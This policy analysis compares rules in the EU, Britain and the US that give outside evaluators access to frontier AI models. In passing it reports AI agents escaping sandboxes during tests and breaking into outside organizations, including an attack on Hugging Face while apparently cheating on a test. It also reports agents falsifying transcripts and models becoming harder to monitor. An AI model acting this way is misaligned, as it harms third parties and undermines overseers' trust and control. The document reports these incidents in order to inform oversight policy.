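The Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. They cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if the developer offers them in the EU. Developers have the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk," a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must evaluate these models, reduce serious risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The Act allows either internal or outside testing, so it doesn't by itself guarantee outside evaluators access to models.

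The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these developers. The table shows its main tools and whether it was publicly known to have used each one by early December 2026.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers | Yes, since August 24 |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself or through experts it appoints | None |
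| Interim measures | Keep a model off the market in an urgent case | None |
| Corrective measures | Require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

An information request must state its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The AI Office can evaluate a model for two reasons, set out on the Commission's *Article 92* page. It can check whether the developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information it requested wasn't enough. It can also investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists, and in that case it doesn't have to request information first.

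The Act mentions access through an API and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. These formal powers cover more access than any outside evaluator is publicly known to have obtained by contract.

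The Commission can also require a developer to switch off logging of what the testers do. This makes it harder for the developer to tailor the model to the tests, a risk that Casper and colleagues raised.

If the Commission appoints outside experts, it can recruit them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or appoint them directly from the scientific panel. It has to consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with one, looking back at least 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify them. An automatic ban would have excluded METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and much of the available expertise. A developer can object to an expert, but the Commission makes the decision. By contrast, Anthropic chose METR itself.

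The EU's rules do less to inform the public. Appointed experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission can't disclose business secrets from the files it gathers in formal proceedings. An expert working for the Commission might see far more than METR did at Anthropic but, unlike METR, be unable to publish any conclusions. The Commission can still act on what its experts find, as bank regulators can act on their examiners' findings.

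Refusing access is an offense in itself under the European Commission's *Article 101*, so the Commission could fine a developer for it without proving that the model was dangerous. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million. A rich developer might accept the fine to protect its secrets, but losing the right to sell the model in the EU would probably cost it more.

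### How the Commission has used its powers

Before its new powers began in August, the Commission depended on developers to give it access voluntarily. OpenAI offered it access to a model in May 2026. The Commission had also met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access, as Landauro (2026) reported in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*. EU officials particularly wanted to examine Claude Mythos because of its hacking ability. A Commission spokesperson said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access "if needed," according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance.

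The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that more than 30 companies received one. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, gives that figure as the number of companies asked about copyright. Fewer companies got questions about safety. The Commission sent those only to some developers of the most advanced models because it was already in close contact with others.

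Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. Developers had mostly treated these as private matters between themselves and the evaluators. Euractiv reports that a company risks a fine for not responding only if it ignores a second request.

In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents in which their agents had broken into outside organizations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The following month, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) described a request for more details. The Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had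 affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

On December 6 the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

The Commission may have trouble showing that the Act applies to these incidents. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore doesn't cover the incidents. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exclusion doesn't apply to "testing in real world conditions," but the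 Act defines this as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, and an agent escaping from a sandbox doesn't fit that definition well.

If the lawyers are right, the Commission has the least power over models that developers use only internally, which are also the models outsiders know least about. It could have the right to inspect the version on sale but not its successor, even if the company were already using the successor to write its code.

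The AI Office also has limited staff. Fortune (2026) reported in July that it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, and it also opened a channel for whistleblowers. By comparison, METR has six people inside Anthropic alone. In November several nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. According to Uuk, they pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. Checking those claims seems the right priority, because a regulator that only sends questions has to trust developers' answers.

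### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The EU's commitments on outside evaluators are mostly in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can use the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duties.

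The list of signatories that the European Commission published in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission now describes most of the relevant developers as signatories.

Signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators will test each model with systemic risk, in addition to the company's own tests. There are two exceptions:

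- The new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception is more worrying because a developer could conclude from its own tests that a new model is no riskier than the last, and so skip the outside test that might have proved it wrong. But it must justify this conclusion to the AI Office, which can ask questions.

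Signatories also promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after a release. These evaluators should be able to use the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and both versions' chain-of-thought where it exists. Each company publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators.

These evaluators get something close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues requested in 2024. The company may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing its model or publishing what they find. "Technical" retaliation presumably includes closing an account. In return, evaluators must not deliberately:

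- disrupt the service
- misuse users' confidential data
- endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone

They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, but the company can't use it to delay publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would make the risk materially worse. Without a fixed limit, a company with a bad result to hide could keep asking for more time.

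The promise appears to cover only evaluators whom the developer has accepted. A researcher who tests the model from an ordinary account, as most do, can't safely rely on it. Even an accepted evaluator would probably have to complain to the AI Office if the developer broke the promise, because the Code is not a contract between the developer and the evaluator.

### Three levels of "appropriate" access

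Signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what this means for a particular model. It allows for "best practice," the "state of the art" or more innovative methods. In their January 2026 paper on expanding access, Charnock and colleagues proposed a level of access for each of these standards. Each level in the table includes all the access in the row above.

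| Level and standard | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, best practice | Queries before release, including to a helpful-only version; raw chain-of-thought; safety filters on or off | System prompt, safeguards and how well they work, topics in the training data, company statements about its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, state of the art | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, the safety filters' responses | Tool settings, detailed methods of the company's tests | At least 20 business days |
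| AL3, more innovative | Activations, gradients, full access to the safety filters | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for large jumps in ability, and AL3 when a release decision depends on the results.

If a company were about to release a model much better at biology than its predecessor and gave evaluators AL2 access, the evaluators would start by reading how the company ran its own tests and which dangerous topics the training data included. Then they would ask the helpful-only version hazardous questions with the filters off. If the model failed to answer, its chain-of-thought might show whether it lacked the knowledge or was withholding it.

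Next they could fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, to see whether this brought out abilities that prompting had missed. Output probabilities would help them estimate the chance of rare harmful answers. Finally, they would turn the filters back on and use their responses to look for dangerous requests that were only just caught, since a small change of wording might get those through. Twenty business days, or about four weeks, is enough time to fix a test that didn't work and run it again.

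The safeguards come mostly from other industries. The weights would stay on the developer's servers, and evaluators would work through an API with accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators would sign confidentiality agreements, see only what their task required, and read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. The developer would record who opened which file. Logging every prompt would be harder to justify, because signatories promise not to store or analyze evaluators' test runs without permission.

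Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer AL2 now. They treat AL3 as experimental because they found no case of a developer giving outside evaluators white-box access to a closed model.

Their levels are an interpretation of the Code and don't bind the Commission. They acknowledge that following best practice or the state of the art may not be enough to comply. The approach is also somewhat circular, because they work out the minimum partly from what companies already do. Access before release counts as best practice because OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon have provided it, so if companies gave less access, the minimum might fall too.

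Time is an exception, because the Code itself gives 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 after signing the Code but before the Commission could enforce it. With longer tests, developers may have to delay a release, or may keep changing the model during those four weeks, so that the results describe a version nobody will use.

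The levels also apply only to testing models for dangerous abilities. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic would not have reached even AL1, because METR had no access to the unreleased models. Regulators who want to judge embedded evaluations will need a different scale.

### Researchers' rights under Article 40

The AI Act gives the Commission rights of access, which an academic can use only if the Commission appoints her. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, gives researchers their own right of access to data. It applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and X, and has separate rules for public and non-public data.

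To get non-public data, a researcher needs approval from the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU headquarters. For most large American platforms, this is Ireland's media regulator. She can apply through her own country's regulator, but it only makes an initial assessment. She must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose her funding and show that she can protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce them, and she must publish the results free of charge.

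The regulator then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information, including trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides. A platform can claim that something is a trade secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI can with their evaluators, but the regulator rules on the platform's claim.

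This procedure has been open only since October 2025, and the main enforcement so far has been over public data, such as posts anyone can see. Researchers, including those at nonprofits, can request public data without a regulator's approval. The Commission found that X banned them from collecting it automatically and put unnecessary obstacles in the way of those who applied for access. It opened proceedings in December 2023, announced preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. The fine also covered X's misleading blue checkmarks and inadequate archive of advertisements. In October 2025, the Commission reached preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok also made public data too hard to get.

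Researchers have also gone to court. In February 2025 a Berlin court ordered X to give data about Germany's upcoming election to the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International. X contested the order, and the election took place before the dispute was over.

Article 40 shows that lawmakers can give outsiders a right of access and still let companies defend their secrets. But such a right can be slow to enforce. The case against X took two years to reach a fine, and a frontier developer may replace its best model several times in that period.

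### Britain's tests by agreement

In November 2023, the British government set up what is now the AI Security Institute as part of its technology department. The institute can't compel a developer to provide a model, answer a question or delay a release. Developers cooperate partly because the institute has skilled staff and can draw on government expertise in subjects like biological weapons and hacking.

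Cooperation has sometimes produced deep access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic let the British institute and its American counterpart test several versions of their safety filters. The companies also shared how the safeguards worked, their known weaknesses, the filters' scores and details of their content policies. This is much of what AL2 would require, though the time allowed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far shorter than AL2 would require. The British institute's access depends on what each developer is willing to give and, for a time in 2026, also depended on the Trump administration.

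An advantage of the voluntary approach is that companies may be more open about weaknesses with the institute because it can't fine them. The institute has also been testing unreleased models for years, whereas the Commission's known formal steps have so far involved only paperwork. The European Commission seems to value cooperation too, since it calls informal technical discussions its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for when these aren't enough. But if talks with a developer fail, the Commission can demand access, while the British institute can only ask again, much as a parliamentary committee has had to do over METR's unredacted report on Anthropic.

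Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first. On November 30 Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

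A reasonable argument for this order is that the leading developers are mostly American, and a British law alone might lead them to delay releasing models in Britain. But negotiations among the G20, which includes both the United States and China, could take years. Even with a compact in place, Parliament would still have to pass a law before the institute could demand a model from a company that had refused.

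## State laws in California, New York and Massachusetts

Several American states have moved faster than Britain to regulate AI developers. Since January 2026, California has required frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law gives outside evaluators a right to enter a company or test its models. Illinois has enacted the first law requiring audits, and the Massachusetts Senate has passed a bill that would also require independent tests of the models themselves.

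| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Outside check it requires | Who picks the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | None | – |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | None | – |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits a year later | Annual audit of compliance | The developer |
| Massachusetts Section 164 | In talks between the Senate and the House | Annual audit, plus tests of the models at least every 120 days | The developer |
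| California AB 1 | Introduced December 7 | Embedded evaluators | The state |

### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

- publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow it
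- summarize their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including how far outside evaluators were involved
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- let employees who work on these risks raise concerns anonymously

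The law also forbids retaliation against those employees for reporting a serious danger. An embedded evaluator isn't an employee of the developer, so this protection probably wouldn't cover METR's staff at Anthropic. The attorney general can sue a company that breaks the law for up to $1 million per violation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on the law's first year, describes the idea behind the law. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence and has government bodies check their claims. Legislators can then use what they learn to write better rules.

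California's SB 53 depends much more on trust in developers than on verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. A company must disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but it could apparently comply by saying it used none. The law also has no safe harbor for independent researchers.

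An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. Legislators dropped this requirement to meet opponents' objections, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but says California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) is more favorable to the law's approach, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against telling developers how to make a model safe, but a less convincing one against audits, since an auditor can check whether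 a company kept its own promises without the state prescribing them.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a reportable incident?

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events. The table applies each part of the definition to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

| Event | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
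| A catastrophic risk results in actual harm | No, because this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | No, for lack of any known injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe | Arguably |

The fourth event excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. The tasks in OpenAI's test were not meant to provoke deception, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts, which is some evidence of deception. The hardest question is whether the breach showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. One could say that it did, because hundreds of agents attacked another company without permission. OpenAI could answer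 that the agents were trying to cheat on a test and came nowhere near causing a billion dollars in damage.

Goyal and colleagues concluded that the law did not cover the breach, but Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office wrote in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether this or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it.

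Under this definition, if a model openly breaks out and attacks another company without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the developer has to report it only if the damage exceeds $1 billion. A law meant to gather evidence should require reports of such near misses.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178* (2026) would narrow the gap because its definition also includes a loss of control that injures nobody but "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk." Such a loss of control would count even if the model deceived no one, but the developer would still have to judge whether the risk was high enough.

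Earlier deadlines would have made little difference in this case. OpenAI found evidence of its agents' role on July 20 and disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, while a 15-day limit would have expired on August 4. The contents required in a report matter more. SB 53 requires a report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use and a short description. METR needed about 1,300 transcripts to work out what the agents had been trying to do. California also keeps these reports confidential and publishes only anonymized, combined information each year.

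### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on changes before she signed it that December. City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, called her proposal "a complete rewrite" of the bill. Legislative leaders won back some of what she had removed, and the two sides agreed to make the law largely match California's. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

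Like SB 53, the act applies to companies with revenue above $500 million. It gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services gets broad power to write and enforce rules. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has more experience examining companies than an emergency services office.

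New York's bill, as introduced, would also have made large developers hire outside auditors and send annual reports to the attorney general, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final law has no such requirement and no whistleblower protections, and its fines are lower than those first proposed. California's law does not require third-party assessments either, although the state's own expert group had recommended them.

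Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year from January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins (2026), a law firm, describes this as a compliance audit with no equivalent in California or New York. Such an audit could show that a company ran the tests it promised, but the tests might still be poor.

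### California's moves toward independent audits

In September 2026, California enacted two laws that prepare for AI audits without requiring them. SB 813 creates a voluntary framework for "independent verification organizations," which must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and be independent of the companies they assess. A state agency will also convene working groups to identify safety standards, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

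On December 7, Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, a much stronger bill. It would have the state assign embedded evaluators to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. Because the threshold is based on spending rather than revenue, the bill would cover a company that trains powerful models with investors' money but has little revenue. Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them.

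AB 1 would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the past summer's losses of control. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain it.

If the state assigned evaluators, developers could no longer pick their own, as Anthropic and OpenAI do now. But an official who assigned a weak or friendly evaluator would leave the developer with an undeserved clean record.

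Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that AB 1 would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ calculations, and that the bill is coauthored by the Assembly's speaker and sponsored by California's Department of Justice. The department also sponsors SB 27, which would limit the share of computing power that developers may devote to AI research. Such a limit works only if someone can check how a company divides its computing power. METR had planned such a check at Anthropic, but the company called it off.

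Legislators will begin serious work on the bills in January 2027. Neither is close to becoming law.

### Section 164 in Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal is Section 164 of a Senate bill on economic development. It copies much of California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue. The Senate then added an amendment on outside verification, *Senate No. 3224* (2026).

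Under the amendment, each large developer would publish a risk report at least every 180 days. The report would have to cover models used only inside the company if they were materially more capable than any the developer had released. It would also have to include enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the risk.

The developer would then hire an outside auditor to check once a year whether it had followed its framework and the law's other transparency rules. At least every 120 days, one or more outside evaluators hired by the developer would assess its models for each type of catastrophic risk and for how far the models could automate AI research. The evaluators would also review the latest risk report and say whether its redactions were appropriate and whether they disagreed with any of its claims. METR did something similar when it compared the public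 and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, but it needed Anthropic's consent.

The schedule is demanding. METR's assessment of Anthropic covered only the speed of research and took 78 days, so a similar one would fill about two-thirds of each 120-day period. Developers could divide the work among several evaluators, as long as each stated what it had covered.

Evaluators would get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted documents and the developer's most capable frontier models. Those models should include unreleased ones, which METR never got to use at Anthropic. The developer would also have to give reasonable answers to evaluators' questions. But the text doesn't mention weights, helpful-only versions or training records, so a developer could argue that API access was all an evaluator reasonably needed. The developer could also restrict note-taking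 and require evaluators to work on its premises.

The evaluators themselves would publish their report within 30 days of giving it to the developer. The bill permits only redactions needed to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A published document would normally have to describe each redaction and the reason for it. These rules are narrower than Anthropic's power to remove "any non-public information" from METR's work, though a company could still claim that much of the best evidence was a trade secret. The amendment doesn't make clear whether the developer or the evaluator would decide what to redact.

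Evaluators would have to be financially independent of the developer and tell the attorney general about their funding and any other work they do for the developer. If the state had arranged no other funding, the developer could pay them market rates, as long as payment didn't depend on the results. The developer could still choose the most lenient qualified evaluator, but the attorney general could publish ratings of evaluators, which would make that choice more embarrassing.

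Only the attorney general could enforce these rules, by suing for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3% under the EU's AI Act.

Another gap is that the penalty clause doesn't mention refusing an evaluator access. It covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and companies that break their own frameworks, so the attorney general might have to argue that the refusal had made a required document inadequate. The developer has to send the attorney general only the redacted audit report, so the official responsible for enforcement would not automatically see what the company had removed.

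The Massachusetts bill may not become law. The House passed its version 148 to 2 on July 8 with no frontier AI provisions, and the Senate passed its own on July 24. Six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two since July 30, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). One of them, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI provisions. The bill will die unless both chambers pass a common text by January 5, 2027.

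On December 3, one House negotiator said that legislators might not finish all 12 of the bills then in House-Senate negotiations, though a Senate negotiator was optimistic. The Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) reports that the AI rules are in a $575 million borrowing package that also contains a disputed change to a tax rebate law. The rules could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic is also at odds with Google and OpenAI over the proposal.

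### Requiring audits before there are auditors

Critics say legislators are ordering audits that nobody yet knows how to do well. The Center for Democracy and Technology sees real benefits in outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. There is also little agreement about which risks matter most. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said in testimony on AI bills in Massachusetts that new evaluation criteria become obsolete almost as soon as they are introduced.

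The experiments on access support some of this. Probes that caught nearly every lie of one kind did poorly on other kinds, and skilled auditors have wrongly concluded that models were hiding something. A weak audit could be worse than none if it reassured people about a dangerous model.

Supporters of a legal requirement reply that there won't be enough methods or auditors until someone has to use them. A legal duty gives evaluators steady work, which makes it worthwhile to train staff and develop better tests. It also produces published reports that others can criticize. The Massachusetts bill tries to speed this up by having the attorney general write standards for evaluators, look into licensing them and support new organizations.

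Financial auditing offers some evidence for both sides. US securities law began requiring independent audits in the 1930s, before accountants had agreed on all the basic checks. In 1938 investigators discovered about $19 million in fictitious assets on the books of the drug company McKesson & Robbins. Its auditors had approved the books partly because they hadn't inspected the company's stock. Accountants then made such inspections standard. The audit requirement led to better methods, but investors relied on bad audits in the meantime, and accounting was already an established profession.

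The objection is much weaker against compliance audits than against evaluations of catastrophic risk. An auditor mostly needs access to records and staff to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, or whether its monitoring was switched on. Estimating the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon depends on science that is still developing.

This makes Illinois's timetable look sensible, since it requires only compliance audits and gives everyone about 18 months to prepare. Massachusetts has the order backward, because its Senate text would start audits and evaluations on January 1, 2027, at least for companies that already qualify, but would give the attorney general a year from the law's effective date to produce the plan for standards. The start date is four days before the legislature's deadline for passing the bill, so the negotiators have good reason to move it,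 and they could schedule it after the standards are ready.

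## Bills in the US Congress

Congress could override these state laws or add to them, but by early December 2026 it had passed no law on frontier AI. Four proposals show what a federal law might look like. All four would have someone other than the developer evaluate the developer's most capable models, and would give the government some way to stop a dangerous one. They differ mainly in whom the evaluators work for and how easily the government could block a release.

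The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the four texts. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version without Obernolte. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which they had outlined in November. The fourth text is the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and that Politico published in October.

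Accounts of the FRONTIER Act contradict each other because they describe different versions. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, summarizes the July bill as overriding state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. But the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which compares the revised bill with the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts.

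In the table, the FRONTIER Act's rules on licensing, access, publication, penalties and timing come from the July text, so the revision may have changed them. A dash marks a detail missing from Hashim and colleagues' comparison or from press accounts of Anthropic's draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | Private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government staff inside the company | Private evaluators |
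| Who approves and pays them | The Commerce Department licenses them; the developer hires them | – | The government employs them | They certify themselves and register with Commerce; the developer may pay |
| Access | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | – | Testing inside the company before internal or public use | – |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days | – | – | – |
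| When government can block a model | When it finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Until it approves the release | When a model seems unacceptably dangerous | When a court agrees that there is an imminent risk of mass harm |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | – | Civil penalties, plus liability for harm to third parties | – |
| Start | Assessments about 18 months after enactment, at the likely earliest | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most other rules after 18 months | – |
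| State laws | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive | Overrides those on frontier AI |

### How the FRONTIER Act's verifiers would work

The *FRONTIER Act*, as introduced in the House in July 2026, sorts companies into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework.

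The strictest rules apply to "very large" developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough, which is much harder than judging whether the company follows it. Unlike California's AB 1, the bill requires revenue for both upper tiers, so a company without sales would need neither an auditor nor a verifier.

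The verifier could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including those for models the company uses only internally. The company could impose only narrow confidentiality rules. If it refused access, it could owe up to $1 million a day. After a year, the total could reach $365 million, about a fifth of average annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as very large. By contrast, the Massachusetts bill doesn't clearly penalize a refusal.

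At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. This would keep the company from asking for changes to a draft before officials saw it, as OpenAI did with METR's report on the Hugging Face breach. The public would get a redacted copy, with a description of each cut and the reason for it.

Federal officials, and state attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports, could challenge a redaction as too broad. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would then have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the unredacted report. If Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment had fallen under this rule, someone outside the company could have judged whether they were justified. Many might still have been allowed, since protecting trade secrets is a permitted reason for redaction.

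The company would still choose its verifier, so it could look for a lenient one. To discourage leniency, the July bill would require Commerce to revoke a verifier's license if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its recommendations. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document any problems they find. Lawsuits would be a weaker deterrent, because the bill protects verifiers from liability for catastrophes except in cases of willful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone.

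The bill's definition of acceptable safety may cause more trouble. A company passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone kill 10,000 people, the expected loss would be 10 lives, and a company that predicted the model's medical research would save 100 could argue that it should pass. Many people would reject that trade, and an evaluator who understands pathogens may be unable to judge whether the medical forecast is realistic.

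The bill defines a reportable incident more simply than California does. Any loss of control of a frontier model counts, even if nobody is injured or deceived. The Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified, and OpenAI would have had to report it within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

Supporters like that the bill leaves the technical details to verifiers. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this lets the rules change as models and safety practices do. Hashim and colleagues, however, call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three December proposals because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Two verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar models, and the government would have no common standard for deciding which was right.

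The July timetable handles the shortage of qualified evaluators better than Massachusetts' does. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have to hire a verifier within a year after Commerce first licensed one able to take on a client. Companies therefore wouldn't have to hire evaluators who don't exist, but the assessments would never start if Commerce never licensed anyone.

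### When the evaluator and the company disagree

The four proposals would handle a disagreement between an evaluator and a company very differently. For example, two weeks before a planned release, an evaluator might find that a model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus. The company might reply that the test was unrealistic and that its filters would stop such requests anyway.

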